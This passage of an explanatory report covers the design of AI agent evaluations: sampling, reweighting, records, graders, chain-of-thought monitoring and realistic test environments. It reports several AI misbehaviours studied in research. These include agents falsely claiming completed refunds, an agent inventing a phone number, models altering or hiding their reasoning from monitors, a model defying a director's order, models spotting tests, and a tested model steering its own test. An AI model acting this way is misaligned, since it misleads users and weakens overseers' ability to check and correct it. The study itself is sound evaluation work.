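The shop claims fewer than 3 unjustified refunds per 1,000 conversations, so it needs about 1,000 runs without an unjustified refund to support the claim with 95% confidence. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 would pass this test only 37% of the time. The shop could instead plan for 2,100 runs and accept up to two failures, which gives about the same confidence and lets this agent pass 65% of the time. It has to choose the plan beforehand, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps extending a failed test until it passes.

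The runs also have to be independent samples of what happens in deployment. Running each of 20 scenarios 50 times gives 1,000 runs, but they may contain little more information than 20 independent runs. Suppose the agent always fails in 2% of customers' situations and never in the rest. A random set of 20 scenarios would include none of the failing situations about two times in three. The shop would then see no failures in 1,000 runs, even though its agent fails in 20 of every 1,000 real conversations.

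*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the intraclass correlation to help evaluators choose between adding tasks and repeating runs. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. When it is high, evaluators learn more from new tasks than from further repeats.

### Correcting for too many hard cases

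Evaluators who use their control to stage difficult situations get a failure rate that doesn't apply to ordinary use. Suppose 1% of refund conversations are hard and the agent fails in 10% of them, while it fails in 0.1% of the rest. The deployment rate is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.199%

This meets the shop's limit of 0.3%. A test in which half the conversations are hard gives

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

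which is 25 times too high. The agent is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of cases differs.

Real tests can distort the mix of inputs much more. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content in 15.9% of cases on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, whereas the rate in real ChatGPT use was 0.038%. The test rate was about 400 times higher, as expected, since OpenAI selected these prompts because earlier models had failed on them.

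If evaluators know how common each kind of case is, they can undo the distortion. In *stratified sampling*, they divide cases into groups, test each group separately, and weight the group results by their shares in deployment. Equivalently, they can weight each conversation by its group's deployment share divided by its share of the test. With 1,000 test conversations, half of them hard, we would expect 50 failures among the hard cases and, on average, 0.5 among the others:

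weight of a hard conversation = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

weight of any other conversation = 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

(0.02 × 50 + 1.98 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.199%

Reweighting removes the distortion on average, but a single test's estimate can still be far from the true rate. The 500 ordinary conversations contain half a failure on average. If a test finds none, the estimate is 0.1%, and if it finds one, the estimate is 0.298%. The half-hard test estimates the overall rate no more precisely than a random sample of the same size, because about half of all failures in deployment come from ordinary conversations. The most efficient share of hard cases here is about 9%, and a test with that share needs roughly 40% fewer conversations for the same precision. Evaluators need rough failure rates in advance to calculate that share. The half-hard test is still much better for studying the hard cases themselves.

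Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. With p(x) as the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) as the unsafe version's, and h(x) equal to 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, the estimate from k samples is

harm rate ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

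This method, importance sampling, matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling would find no instances about 95% of the time. It requires access to the model's internal activity and probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.

A reweighted result is only as accurate as its weights. If 3% of refund conversations are hard instead of 1%, the deployment rate is 0.397% and the shop's claim is false, even though the test was run correctly. The claim holds only if the share of hard cases is below about 2%. If the shop got its 1% from finding 10 hard cases in 1,000 past conversations, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the claim holds across that range, but only narrowly at the top.

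Shares of past conversations are especially poor weights for attacks. A fraudster who finds a story that works one time in ten will use it again and may tell others, so it is hard to predict from last month's conversations how often the story will come up next month. The shop should report each attack's success rate separately, because an average that gives the attack a small weight can hide it.

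Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that the test leaves out. Suppose 0.5% of real conversations come from someone using a stolen account, and the test includes none. The agent might refuse all of these people or pay all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.7%. Importance sampling has the same limitation, because the unsafe version must be able to produce every answer the original model can. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for rare failures in ChatGPT, but note that it would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out. For the refund agent, the shop can narrow the range by staging stolen accounts, even without knowing how common they are. If the agent wrongly pays in 10% of those runs, and stolen accounts make up no more than 0.5% of conversations, they add at most 0.05 percentage points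 to the overall rate.

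## What must evaluators be able to observe?

When a shop tests an AI agent with a staged refund request from a stolen account, the result is useful only if a record shows who really owns the account. The agent's messages and the payment ledger don't show this. Evaluators have to decide before the test which facts to record, because they often can't reconstruct them afterwards.

### Working back from the claim

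Evaluators can decide what to record by listing the ways their claim could be false and asking which fact would reveal each one. The shop claims its agent pays an unjustified refund in fewer than 3 in 1,000 conversations.

| What could go wrong | Fact that would show it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel had arrived | Where the parcel really was | The scenario's order history |
| The agent paid twice after a timeout | The number of transfers | The payment processor's ledger |
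| The return period had ended | The delivery date and the policy in force | Order history, dated policy versions |
| The request came from a stolen account | Who was writing | The scenario's description of the customer |
| An employee cancelled a wrong refund | Who stopped the payment | A log of interventions |

The last row is easy to forget. If nobody logs the employee's cancellation, the ledger shows no problem, and evaluators credit the agent for the employee's good judgement.

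Evaluators need records of the inputs, the environment's hidden state (facts the agent can't see), the effects and any interventions. To find the cause of a failure, they also need the agent's actions and the tools' responses. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent that paid twice did so because of a timeout or because it misread a reply. Where they have access, they can also keep the model's written reasoning. Singh and colleagues add the test software's configuration, because a change in how it schedules tasks can look like an improvement in the system being tested.

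When an agent issues refunds, evaluators may need to check three separate facts: whether the agent told the customer the refund was made, whether the database records it, and whether the customer received the money. The payment tool may create a database entry when the agent calls it, but the bank may then reject the transfer because the customer has closed the account. The money may also arrive even though a timeout prevented the entry from being created. Evaluators need to know whether the customer received the money to support a claim about unjustified refunds, and they need all three facts to support a claim that the agent tells customers the truth. A simulated shop has no real bank accounts, so a test there can show at most that the simulated bank accepted the transfer.

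Singh and colleagues recommend checking whether the logs contain the variables in the claim and whether any records are missing. Evaluators can find gaps by comparing two records of the same events, such as the agent's payment calls and the processor's ledger. Even small gaps matter when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 conversations have no ledger record, those 10 conversations could contain more unjustified refunds than the claim allows. The fault that lost the records may also have caused double payments.

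The records also have to agree on the time. Suppose the courier's clock is five seconds slow, and a parcel arrives three seconds after the agent pays. The combined log shows the delivery two seconds before the payment, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the delivery when it paid.

### A camera in a smart home

Software records can agree with each other and still be wrong about the physical world. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a smart home. They ran the same commands in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, where they pointed a camera at the smart lights. The camera had no part in controlling the lights, so its measurements were independent of the home's software.

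The researchers checked that the camera could reliably detect whether the light was on. They compared its brightness readings with the light on and off, and required a difference of at least 10 units and at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. Daylight sometimes made the camera unreliable, so they discarded those sessions. When a measurement was missing, they gave no verdict instead of assuming that the simulator was right.

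SimuHome passed all 240 trials in which a command switched a single light. The researchers checked the same 240 trials in the real home in four ways:

| Check in the real home | Failures |
|---|---|
| Completion, read as soon as the command returned | 240 |
| State reported by the home's software after a chosen delay | 20 |
| The light itself, seen by the camera after that delay | 42 |
| Final state, once the light had settled | 0 |

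The 42 failures are therefore among the 240 trials that the simulator had passed. Zhan and colleagues call the share of simulated passes that fail in reality the false clearance risk:

P(real trial fails | simulated trial passes) = 42/240 = 17.5%

These lights had received a command to switch off but were still on when the researchers checked a fraction of a second later, though all of them did then go off. Such delays hardly matter for a claim that the lights are off while the family is away. But an agent that checks after a tenth of a second and reports "the light is off" may be wrong at that moment. The 17.5% depends on which commands and delays the researchers chose, so it isn't a general failure rate for smart homes.

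The home's software reported the wrong state in only 20 trials, so evaluators who relied on it would have missed at least 22 of the failures that the camera caught. Other devices had larger errors. In the two clearest cases, the software's record of a television stayed out of date for at least about 160 seconds after someone switched it on by other means. A door sensor that was opened and closed 20 times produced 85 recorded changes instead of 40.

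The researchers then tried to predict which passes would fail. From the earlier trials, they built a risk profile that gives a failure rate for each combination of check, command and *path* (the route from a trigger to a device). With k failures in n trials, the estimated rate is

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

The researchers locked the profile and tested it on a path they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor switches a lamp on or off. For this test, the passes came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The camera recorded 7 failures in a first set of 36 trials and 31 in a later set of 96. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better.

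| Forecast | First 36 trials | Later 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past rate for the path and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table for each action and device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Predicting the overall failure rate for every trial, with that rate known in advance, would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. The profile did better, so it had some ability to tell risky passes from safe ones. It also beat the past rate for the path in all eleven sessions. However, the lookup table beat the profile in seven of the eight later sessions, when the researchers controlled the room's light with curtains. Six of those eight sessions had identical outcomes, so the eight together provide much less evidence than eight independent tests would.

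All the evidence for the profile comes from one home. In an office and a second home, the researchers found no failures in reported or final states in 200 trials, probably because the relay software there waits for the device's confirmation. The cameras at those sites couldn't time sub-second effects, so the researchers may have missed brief failures. Running a second simulator didn't help, because it never disagreed with SimuHome on any trial that both could judge, including those that failed in the real home.

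For the refund agent, a bank statement could serve the same purpose as the camera. The shop's software and its simulator may both treat a payment as finished when the call returns, and only a record from outside both systems would reveal that mistake.

### How graders go wrong

Evaluators also need a way to turn the records into a verdict. The simplest grader is a program that checks the final state, such as whether the ledger contains the right refund. Such programs are sometimes wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Chu et al., 2026) examined 413 failures of one strong agent and traced 98 of them to the checker. In 79 of these cases, the instructions hadn't mentioned the criterion the agent failed, and in the other 19 the checker contradicted the instructions.

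Many evaluators use language models as graders because these models can judge conversations that no simple rule covers. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such graders on *false success*, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the stored data show otherwise. In one example, an airline agent announced a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Across 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, false success made up 45% of failures in the airline conversations and 47% in the shop conversations. In each setting, that was roughly one in ten of all conversations.

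Five language models, given various instructions, graded a sample of these conversations. None got an AUROC above 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages swayed the graders. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, though it might fail if agents changed how they write.

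In the benchmark's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result, false successes made up only 3% of failures. This suggests that letting the customer check the result is an easy safeguard, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too. The evidence comes from a single-author workshop paper that labelled false successes by searching for phrases. A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

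The graders' main handicap was that they couldn't look in the database. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists a similar error for phone agents, where graders that see screenshots miss changes that don't appear on the screen. Evaluators can let the grader run its own queries. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader counted 200 new customer records and compared several with the task's data before accepting an agent's work. The paper reports that such graders are still prone to confirmation bias.

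A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues (2026), which found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes on τ-bench. The refund agent may pay the right customer without checking who was writing, and evaluators would need the log of its actions to notice this.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. Then

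measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of unjustified refunds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations. An agent with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 conversations would have a measured rate of 5.9 per 1,000, and an agent with a true rate of 5 would have a measured rate of 9.5. Both would appear to exceed the shop's limit of 3, although the first agent meets it. If people recheck every flagged conversation, they can remove the false alarms and get rates of 0.9 and 4.5. To find the failures the grader missed, they would have to read conversations it didn't flag, which contain only about one failure in 2,000 for the worse agent.

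### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text can help explain a failure. For example, it can help show whether an agent believed a customer's lie or noticed the lie but paid anyway, which the ledger can't show because the entry is the same in both cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the method is imperfect and may stop working as models change.

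Evaluators can't always read a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can leave out doubts and changes of mind, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

When Williams and colleagues hid the model's reasoning from graders, the average error of the forecasts from public conversations rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold for misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tool use. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), so the study establishes neither that access to the reasoning helps nor that graders don't need it. The average may also hide differences between categories. In one category, the model states as fact something its reasoning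 treats as untrue, which graders can hardly identify without seeing the reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Zaman and Srivastava object that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

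Reading the reasoning can make a grader miss more violations. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI, which published the result, didn't give the number of cases or explain the higher miss rate. Perhaps a plausible justification persuades the grader, especially when the grader and the model it checks are from the same family. In other experiments, reasoning helped graders find problems they had missed in the actions alone.

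Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three language models even more help. It saw a piece of code, another model's reasoning and answer about the code's security, and the correct answer. On 59 analyses by one model, the jury chose the right label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across analyses by three models, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. Two people who judged the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

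In a second experiment by the same researchers, a grader correctly identified whether a hint had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. To show that reasoning is useful evidence, evaluators therefore have to compare results with and without it.

The outlook has worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models could rarely control their reasoning text on request, which made it harder for them to hide things. By September, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, this had changed. When the reasoning was of medium length, GPT-5.5 could alter it as instructed only 1.7% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded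 that models' chains of thought will probably become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, although the paper's two measures are imperfect proxies.

OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that the worrying results about hidden reasoning come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests can show that a model is able to hide its reasoning without showing how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also says that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A remark such as "the customer is lying, but I'll pay" is a good reason to inspect a refund, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Evaluators therefore need the record of actions and effects whether or not the model writes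 any.

### What evaluators can't see after release

After release, evaluators no longer have a scripted order history to check refunds against. They can learn of some errors from complaints, but customers wrongly denied a refund are more likely to complain than those wrongly given one.

Suppose the shop reviews 10,000 real conversations. It finds 20 with unjustified refunds, clears 9,900 and can't resolve the other 80. Between 20 and 100 conversations could therefore have unjustified refunds, a rate of 0.2% to 1%. The limit is 0.3%, so the shop can't tell whether its claim is true. If it counts every unresolved case as justified, the claim will appear to be true. It should report the unresolved cases separately, as Zhan and colleagues do.

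Privacy rules remove further evidence. Williams and colleagues excluded some ChatGPT traffic, including Temporary Chats, and automatically removed identifying details from the rest. A shop that does the same protects its customers, but may be unable to link a conversation to a bank dispute that arrives a month later. Technical limits can also remove evidence. If the shop had to exclude conversations with attachments, as OpenAI did, it would lose those in which customers send photos of damaged parcels.

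Delayed effects make early results look better than they are. If the agent pays 4 unjustified refunds per 1,000 conversations and half of them are discovered within a month, a review after one month finds at most 2 per 1,000, and the agent appears to be within its limit.

All this weakens the comparison that would validate the test. If there are no false alarms, then

measured test rate / measured deployment rate = (true test rate × share detected in test) / (true deployment rate × share detected in deployment)

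If evaluators detect every failure in the test but only half of those in deployment, a perfectly faithful test will seem to overstate the failure rate by a factor of two, while a test that produces half as many failures as real use will seem accurate.

Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same graders for their forecasts and for real conversations. But both failure rates omit any failure that the graders can't recognise, so they can agree even if both are far too low. The graders also judged only the model's last reply, which excludes harm that becomes visible later.

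The shop can make a fairer comparison by grading its test twice, first with the full order history and then with only the records it would have for real customers after the same number of days. The second result is the one to compare with deployment. The gap between the two results is an estimate of how much the shop's monitoring will miss, provided that failures are as easy to spot in real conversations as in simulated ones. To check that assumption, the shop could investigate a random sample of real refunds more thoroughly, for example by asking the courier for proof of delivery, although some of those cases will remain unresolved too.

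## Why do the three measures conflict, and which conflicts can be reduced?

Improving fidelity, controllability or observability often reduces one of the others. For example, when the shop investigates real refunds, it gets real customers but can't choose which problems they bring. To choose the problems, it has to use its simulated shop and invent the customers. Better engineering can reduce some of these losses, but others would remain whatever tools were used.

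### Scripted tests and live tests

A script makes the simulated customer send the same complaint in every run, and a reset restores the same database. If the agent then pays once in one run and twice in the next, evaluators know that neither the complaint nor the data caused the difference. But fifty runs of one script test the agent on only one complaint, while fifty real customers would send different ones, including some that nobody at the shop would have thought of.

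A live test restores this variety, but evaluators can't repeat it. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where to find some login details. The agent also invented a phone number for the review. The evaluators would have missed this if their test had ended with a working app.

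A second attempt would be a different test, because Apple may have changed its forms and the new agent may find a description of the first attempt online. Differences between runs can also be larger than differences between agents. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend such tests for finding out what an agent can do, not for ranking agents.

The realism was also expensive. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development. The rest paid for the agent to check repeatedly whether Apple had finished its review. With a mock App Store that reviewed apps instantly, evaluators could have run the experiment about 40 times for the same money, but the mock reviewer would have objected only to problems the evaluators had anticipated.

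Evaluators can keep some control in a live setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) discusses employees who must approve an agent's actions. To find out whether these employees still read what they approve, evaluators can slip incorrect proposals into the queue and block them before they take effect. The evaluators choose the error and when it appears, while the employees and their workload are real.

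### Instruments that change the result

Suppose the refund agent sends a payment, gets no reply and checks the ledger 20 milliseconds later. The payment takes 30 milliseconds to appear there, so the agent finds nothing and pays again. To find out why, evaluators add detailed logging, which delays each check by 15 milliseconds. The agent now checks after 35 milliseconds, finds the payment and stops. The fault has disappeared, but it will return when the shop removes the logging before launch. Programmers call this the *probe effect*, where measuring a program changes its timing, which can change the order of events.

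Tools for controlling a test can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues warn that simulators with unsynchronised clocks can introduce pauses and put events in the wrong order, which distorts the response that evaluators measure.

Instruments can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. If evaluators give the agent an extra tool called "audit_log", or make it explain every step, its input contains something it won't contain in deployment. This can change a language model's behaviour even if the timing stays the same.

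Evaluators can avoid much of this by recording events in a place the agent doesn't read and without making the agent wait, for example in the payment processor's own ledger. They can also keep the same logging after release, so that it affects the test and deployment alike. To check for a probe effect, they can run the same scenarios with detailed logging on and off and compare the final ledgers. This comparison won't reveal changes in events that only the detailed log records.

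### Many controls, many possible causes

Control often improves observability because evaluators know what they scripted. But each condition they vary is another possible cause of the outcome. If the customer's patience, the courier's delay, the order value and the payment timeout all vary, evaluators can't tell from a single wrong refund which of them mattered.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by switching each of the four conditions on or off by an independent coin toss in each conversation and recording the results. In 1,000 conversations, each condition is on in about 500, so evaluators can estimate all four average effects from the same conversations. Combinations remain harder to study, because all four conditions are on together in only about 62 conversations.

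Coin tosses don't help when a person intervenes in response to what the agent does. Kapoor and colleagues allow people to help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a puzzle that blocks bots. This can show what the agent can do, but it makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. They recommend documenting every intervention and publishing the logs. But the transcript of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and reviewers may miss something important.

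### McGrath's argument

In *Dilemmatics* (1981), the psychologist Joseph McGrath described a similar problem in research on human behaviour. He argued that researchers want a study to have generality across people, precision in controlling and measuring behaviour, and realism in the situation, but no single study can maximise all three because the steps that increase one tend to reduce another. A laboratory experiment is precise but puts people in an artificial situation. A field study takes place in a natural situation, but intervening to gain precision makes it less natural. A survey can reach many people, but it takes them out of the situation and records only their answers. McGrath recommended combining methods with different weaknesses.

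His realism corresponds roughly to fidelity. His precision covers both controllability and observability, so his scheme doesn't show conflicts between those two. Generality doesn't correspond directly to any of the three properties, but it matters when evaluators want to compare deployments. Hsu and colleagues point out that a test in a bank's own environment closely matches that bank's use, but its results are hard to compare with another bank's. A shared reference environment makes results comparable, but it's uncertain how well they apply to either bank.

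McGrath's argument applies less strictly to software than to people. A person remembers an experiment, so researchers can't repeat it on them from the same starting point, but evaluators can copy an AI agent, restore its starting state and run it a thousand times. If everything the agent interacts with in deployment is also software that evaluators can copy, the test can be both realistic and tightly controlled. A coding agent that only edits files and runs programs inside a container comes close to this. But if the result depends on a customer, an App Store reviewer or a website that other people keep changing, McGrath's argument applies again.

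Tests with many interacting agents add a conflict over scale. *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks for environments that are realistic, reproducible and large enough for a realistic number of agents. It suggests using smaller models to imitate the most advanced ones. This would save money, but evaluators would also have to check how accurate that imitation is.

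### Revising every simulated event

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make simulated tests more realistic without giving up control. They used Petri, where the auditor model plays both the user and the tools. The auditor gets a short plan that describes what to test. In an ordinary Petri test, it writes a message or a tool response and sends it straight to the model under test. The researchers added several steps before sending:

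1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool response.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 once.

The auditor does this with four separate drafts, and the four results are then compared in a knockout tournament. A single turn therefore takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons before the tested model receives anything.

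The researchers ran 149 plans on each of four models, with up to 30 auditor turns per test. They measured the realism win rate, with the tested model as the judge.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, refined | Cost per test, ordinary | Cost per test, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
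| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The costs come from a subset of 50 plans. The refined figures are estimates for an efficient version of the software, and the researchers' own runs cost more.

All four win rates rose but are still far below the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell tests from real use. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, the lower bound on total variation distance falls from about 0.55 to 0.28 for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.80 to 0.63 for Opus 4.8.

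The auditor also followed its plan less closely. Language model judges rated adherence, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other three models. In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34% and lowered adherence from 0.89 to 0.79. Adherence fell even though the researchers had told the critic not to contradict the plan and had reminded the auditor of it halfway through the test.

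Straying from the plan doesn't explain most of the gain in realism, because the win rate also rose on plans where adherence barely changed. But it can determine what evaluators learn. In one plan, the tested model monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the ordinary test, GPT-5.5 finds serious violations, alerts the regulator, and later does so again against a director's order. In the refined test, emissions stay within the permit, the manager is available, and nobody gives such an order. GPT-5.5 behaves well, but evaluators don't learn whether it would disobey one.

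When the researchers ran the same plan on Sonnet 4.6, the refined test did lead to a crisis, and the model alerted the regulator. Each model's critiques had shaped its own test, so the two results don't show which model is more cautious in the same situation.

Refined tests also take longer to reach the situation they are meant to examine. The share of tests that used all 30 turns rose from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6. At least two of the GPT-5.5 tests ended after only routine work.

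In other cases, the added realism revealed a failure. One plan makes the model a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary test makes this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses to help. In the refined test, the instructions read like those of any online shop, and the customer asks for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searches and returns a ranked list, and recognises its mistake only a turn later. Evaluators who ran only the ordinary test would have overestimated how reliably it refuses.

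### Using a real coding agent's software

The second method by Ahlqvist and colleagues, DISH, targets the environment instead of the auditor's drafts. It runs the tested model inside the software of a real coding agent, such as Claude Code for Claude models or Codex for GPT-5.5, so the model receives that software's real instructions, tool definitions and reminders. The auditor keeps control by intercepting the messages between the software and the model, and still invents the tool responses.

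On 12 coding plans and 12 reworded versions, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were one or two percentage points and not statistically significant. Combining DISH with refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, although GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. For recreating ordinary coding tasks from real sessions, the combination was not consistently better than one method alone.

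The gains don't seem to come only from the judge seeing the real software's text. When the researchers removed the software's instructions, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts, DISH still had a higher win rate than ordinary Petri for most models. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the advantage roughly disappeared. DISH didn't make models less likely to say they were in a test.

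### Better tests or more attempts?

Evaluators could instead spend the money for refinement on longer ordinary tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the two on 50 plans. In the longer tests, the auditor had 235 turns instead of 30 and could go back and try other approaches, so it typically made five to nine attempts per test. At the corrected prices, the longer tests cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as refinement.

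The extra attempts brought out more troubling behaviour but hardly improved realism. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refinement and 9% for an ordinary test. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most realistic attempt was not clearly more realistic than an ordinary test. The researchers chose this attempt using half of the comparisons with real transcripts and scored it on the other half. Using the same comparisons for both would have raised the Sonnet figure to 26%, partly because the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by chance.

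The result for troubling behaviour calls for similar caution, because it compares the worst of several attempts with a single refined test. Attempts from the fourth on also strayed far from the plan, with adherence around 0.5. Among attempts that stayed close to the plan, the worst Sonnet attempt scored almost the same for troubling behaviour as the refined test (0.36 and 0.35).

More attempts therefore help evaluators find out what a model can be provoked into doing. Refinement is more useful if they suspect that the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Neither method shows how often the model would fail in deployment, because the researchers wrote the plans to provoke trouble rather than sampling them from real use.

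### The tested model as critic, selector and judge

In the refinement experiment, copies of the tested model criticise the drafts, choose between them and later rate how realistic the whole test is. This makes sense because evaluators want to remove the clues that this particular model detects. But the process may also teach the auditor to produce whatever this model happens to rate highly, and the same model would then give the test a high realism score.

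To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding tests for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those for GPT-5.5. Both methods still beat ordinary Petri, and the combination still came first. So the gains don't depend entirely on a model judging its own suggestions, though the two judges may share blind spots.

The critic's role is more worrying, because it gives the tested model influence over its own test. On ten plans prone to drift, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques had mentioned the plan's specific goal, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

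Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 weakened the test deliberately, and the researchers saw no signs of collusion, though they didn't investigate it. But if careless advice can steer a test away from its purpose, deliberate advice could too. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using another model as the critic and the tested model only as a judge. This may make the test less realistic, because the other model may miss clues that the tested model would notice.

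The judge's rankings were also inconsistent. In 13 of 250 comparisons on recreated coding tasks, the ordinary Petri test beat the real transcript in one of the two presentation orders, while the DISH test lost in both. Yet when the judge compared the two tests directly, it preferred DISH both times. So the win rates don't measure realism as a single quantity. One test may have better tool responses and another a more natural ending, so a test's result depends on what the judge compares it with.

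### Six test designs compared

Petri is only one test design, and the table compares common ways to test the refund agent. In tests that use recorded logs, the agent writes only the next message. In tests that replay production traffic, it continues recent conversations, and simulated or copied tools respond to it.

| Design | Fidelity | Control | Observability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Real requests, but no responses to the new agent's actions | Exact repeats, but no new situations | Only what somebody recorded at the time | Low once the logs exist |
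| Simulated tools | Depends on the simulator, often weak on stored data | High, including rare events | High, with a known order history | Low, but about 18 to 29 times higher with refinement |
| Full replica of the software | High for software, low for customers and outside firms | High, including faults and resets | High, including internal data | High to build, then low per run |
| Replayed production traffic | Real openings, imitated responses | Evaluators choose the openings but can't get the real customer's next reply | Full record of new actions, but the truth about an order may be unknown | Moderate, and requires access to private conversations |
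| Supervised trial | High for the customers and weeks it covers | Low, mostly limits on customers and payments | Moderate, as staff can investigate cases | High per conversation |
| Live monitoring | Complete, since this is deployment | Very low | Limited to available records and complaints | Low per conversation, but continuous |

A supervised trial differs slightly from deployment because an employee who stops a bad refund changes the outcome. Live monitoring avoids this difference and is the only design in the table that follows changes in customers' behaviour as they happen. But Singh and colleagues note that it continually exposes data and protects people only if somebody fixes problems in time.

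A test design can combine fidelity with control. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method in which evaluators replay a real agent's work and add a test request at the end. The long history is real, and the evaluators control the final request. For the refund agent, they could replay a customer's first three messages and then add a demand for a second refund. The new demand might still look out of place, and the real customer might never have made it.

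### What engineering can and can't change

Evaluators could probably prevent much of the drift in refined tests by holding fixed the few events that define the test, such as excess emissions and an order to keep quiet, and letting the critic revise everything else. They could then report how often those events occurred. Discarding runs that lack those events would be risky, because the agent may have influenced whether they occurred. For example, a refund agent that calms customers early will meet fewer furious ones, and evaluators who keep only the furious conversations will miss this strength.

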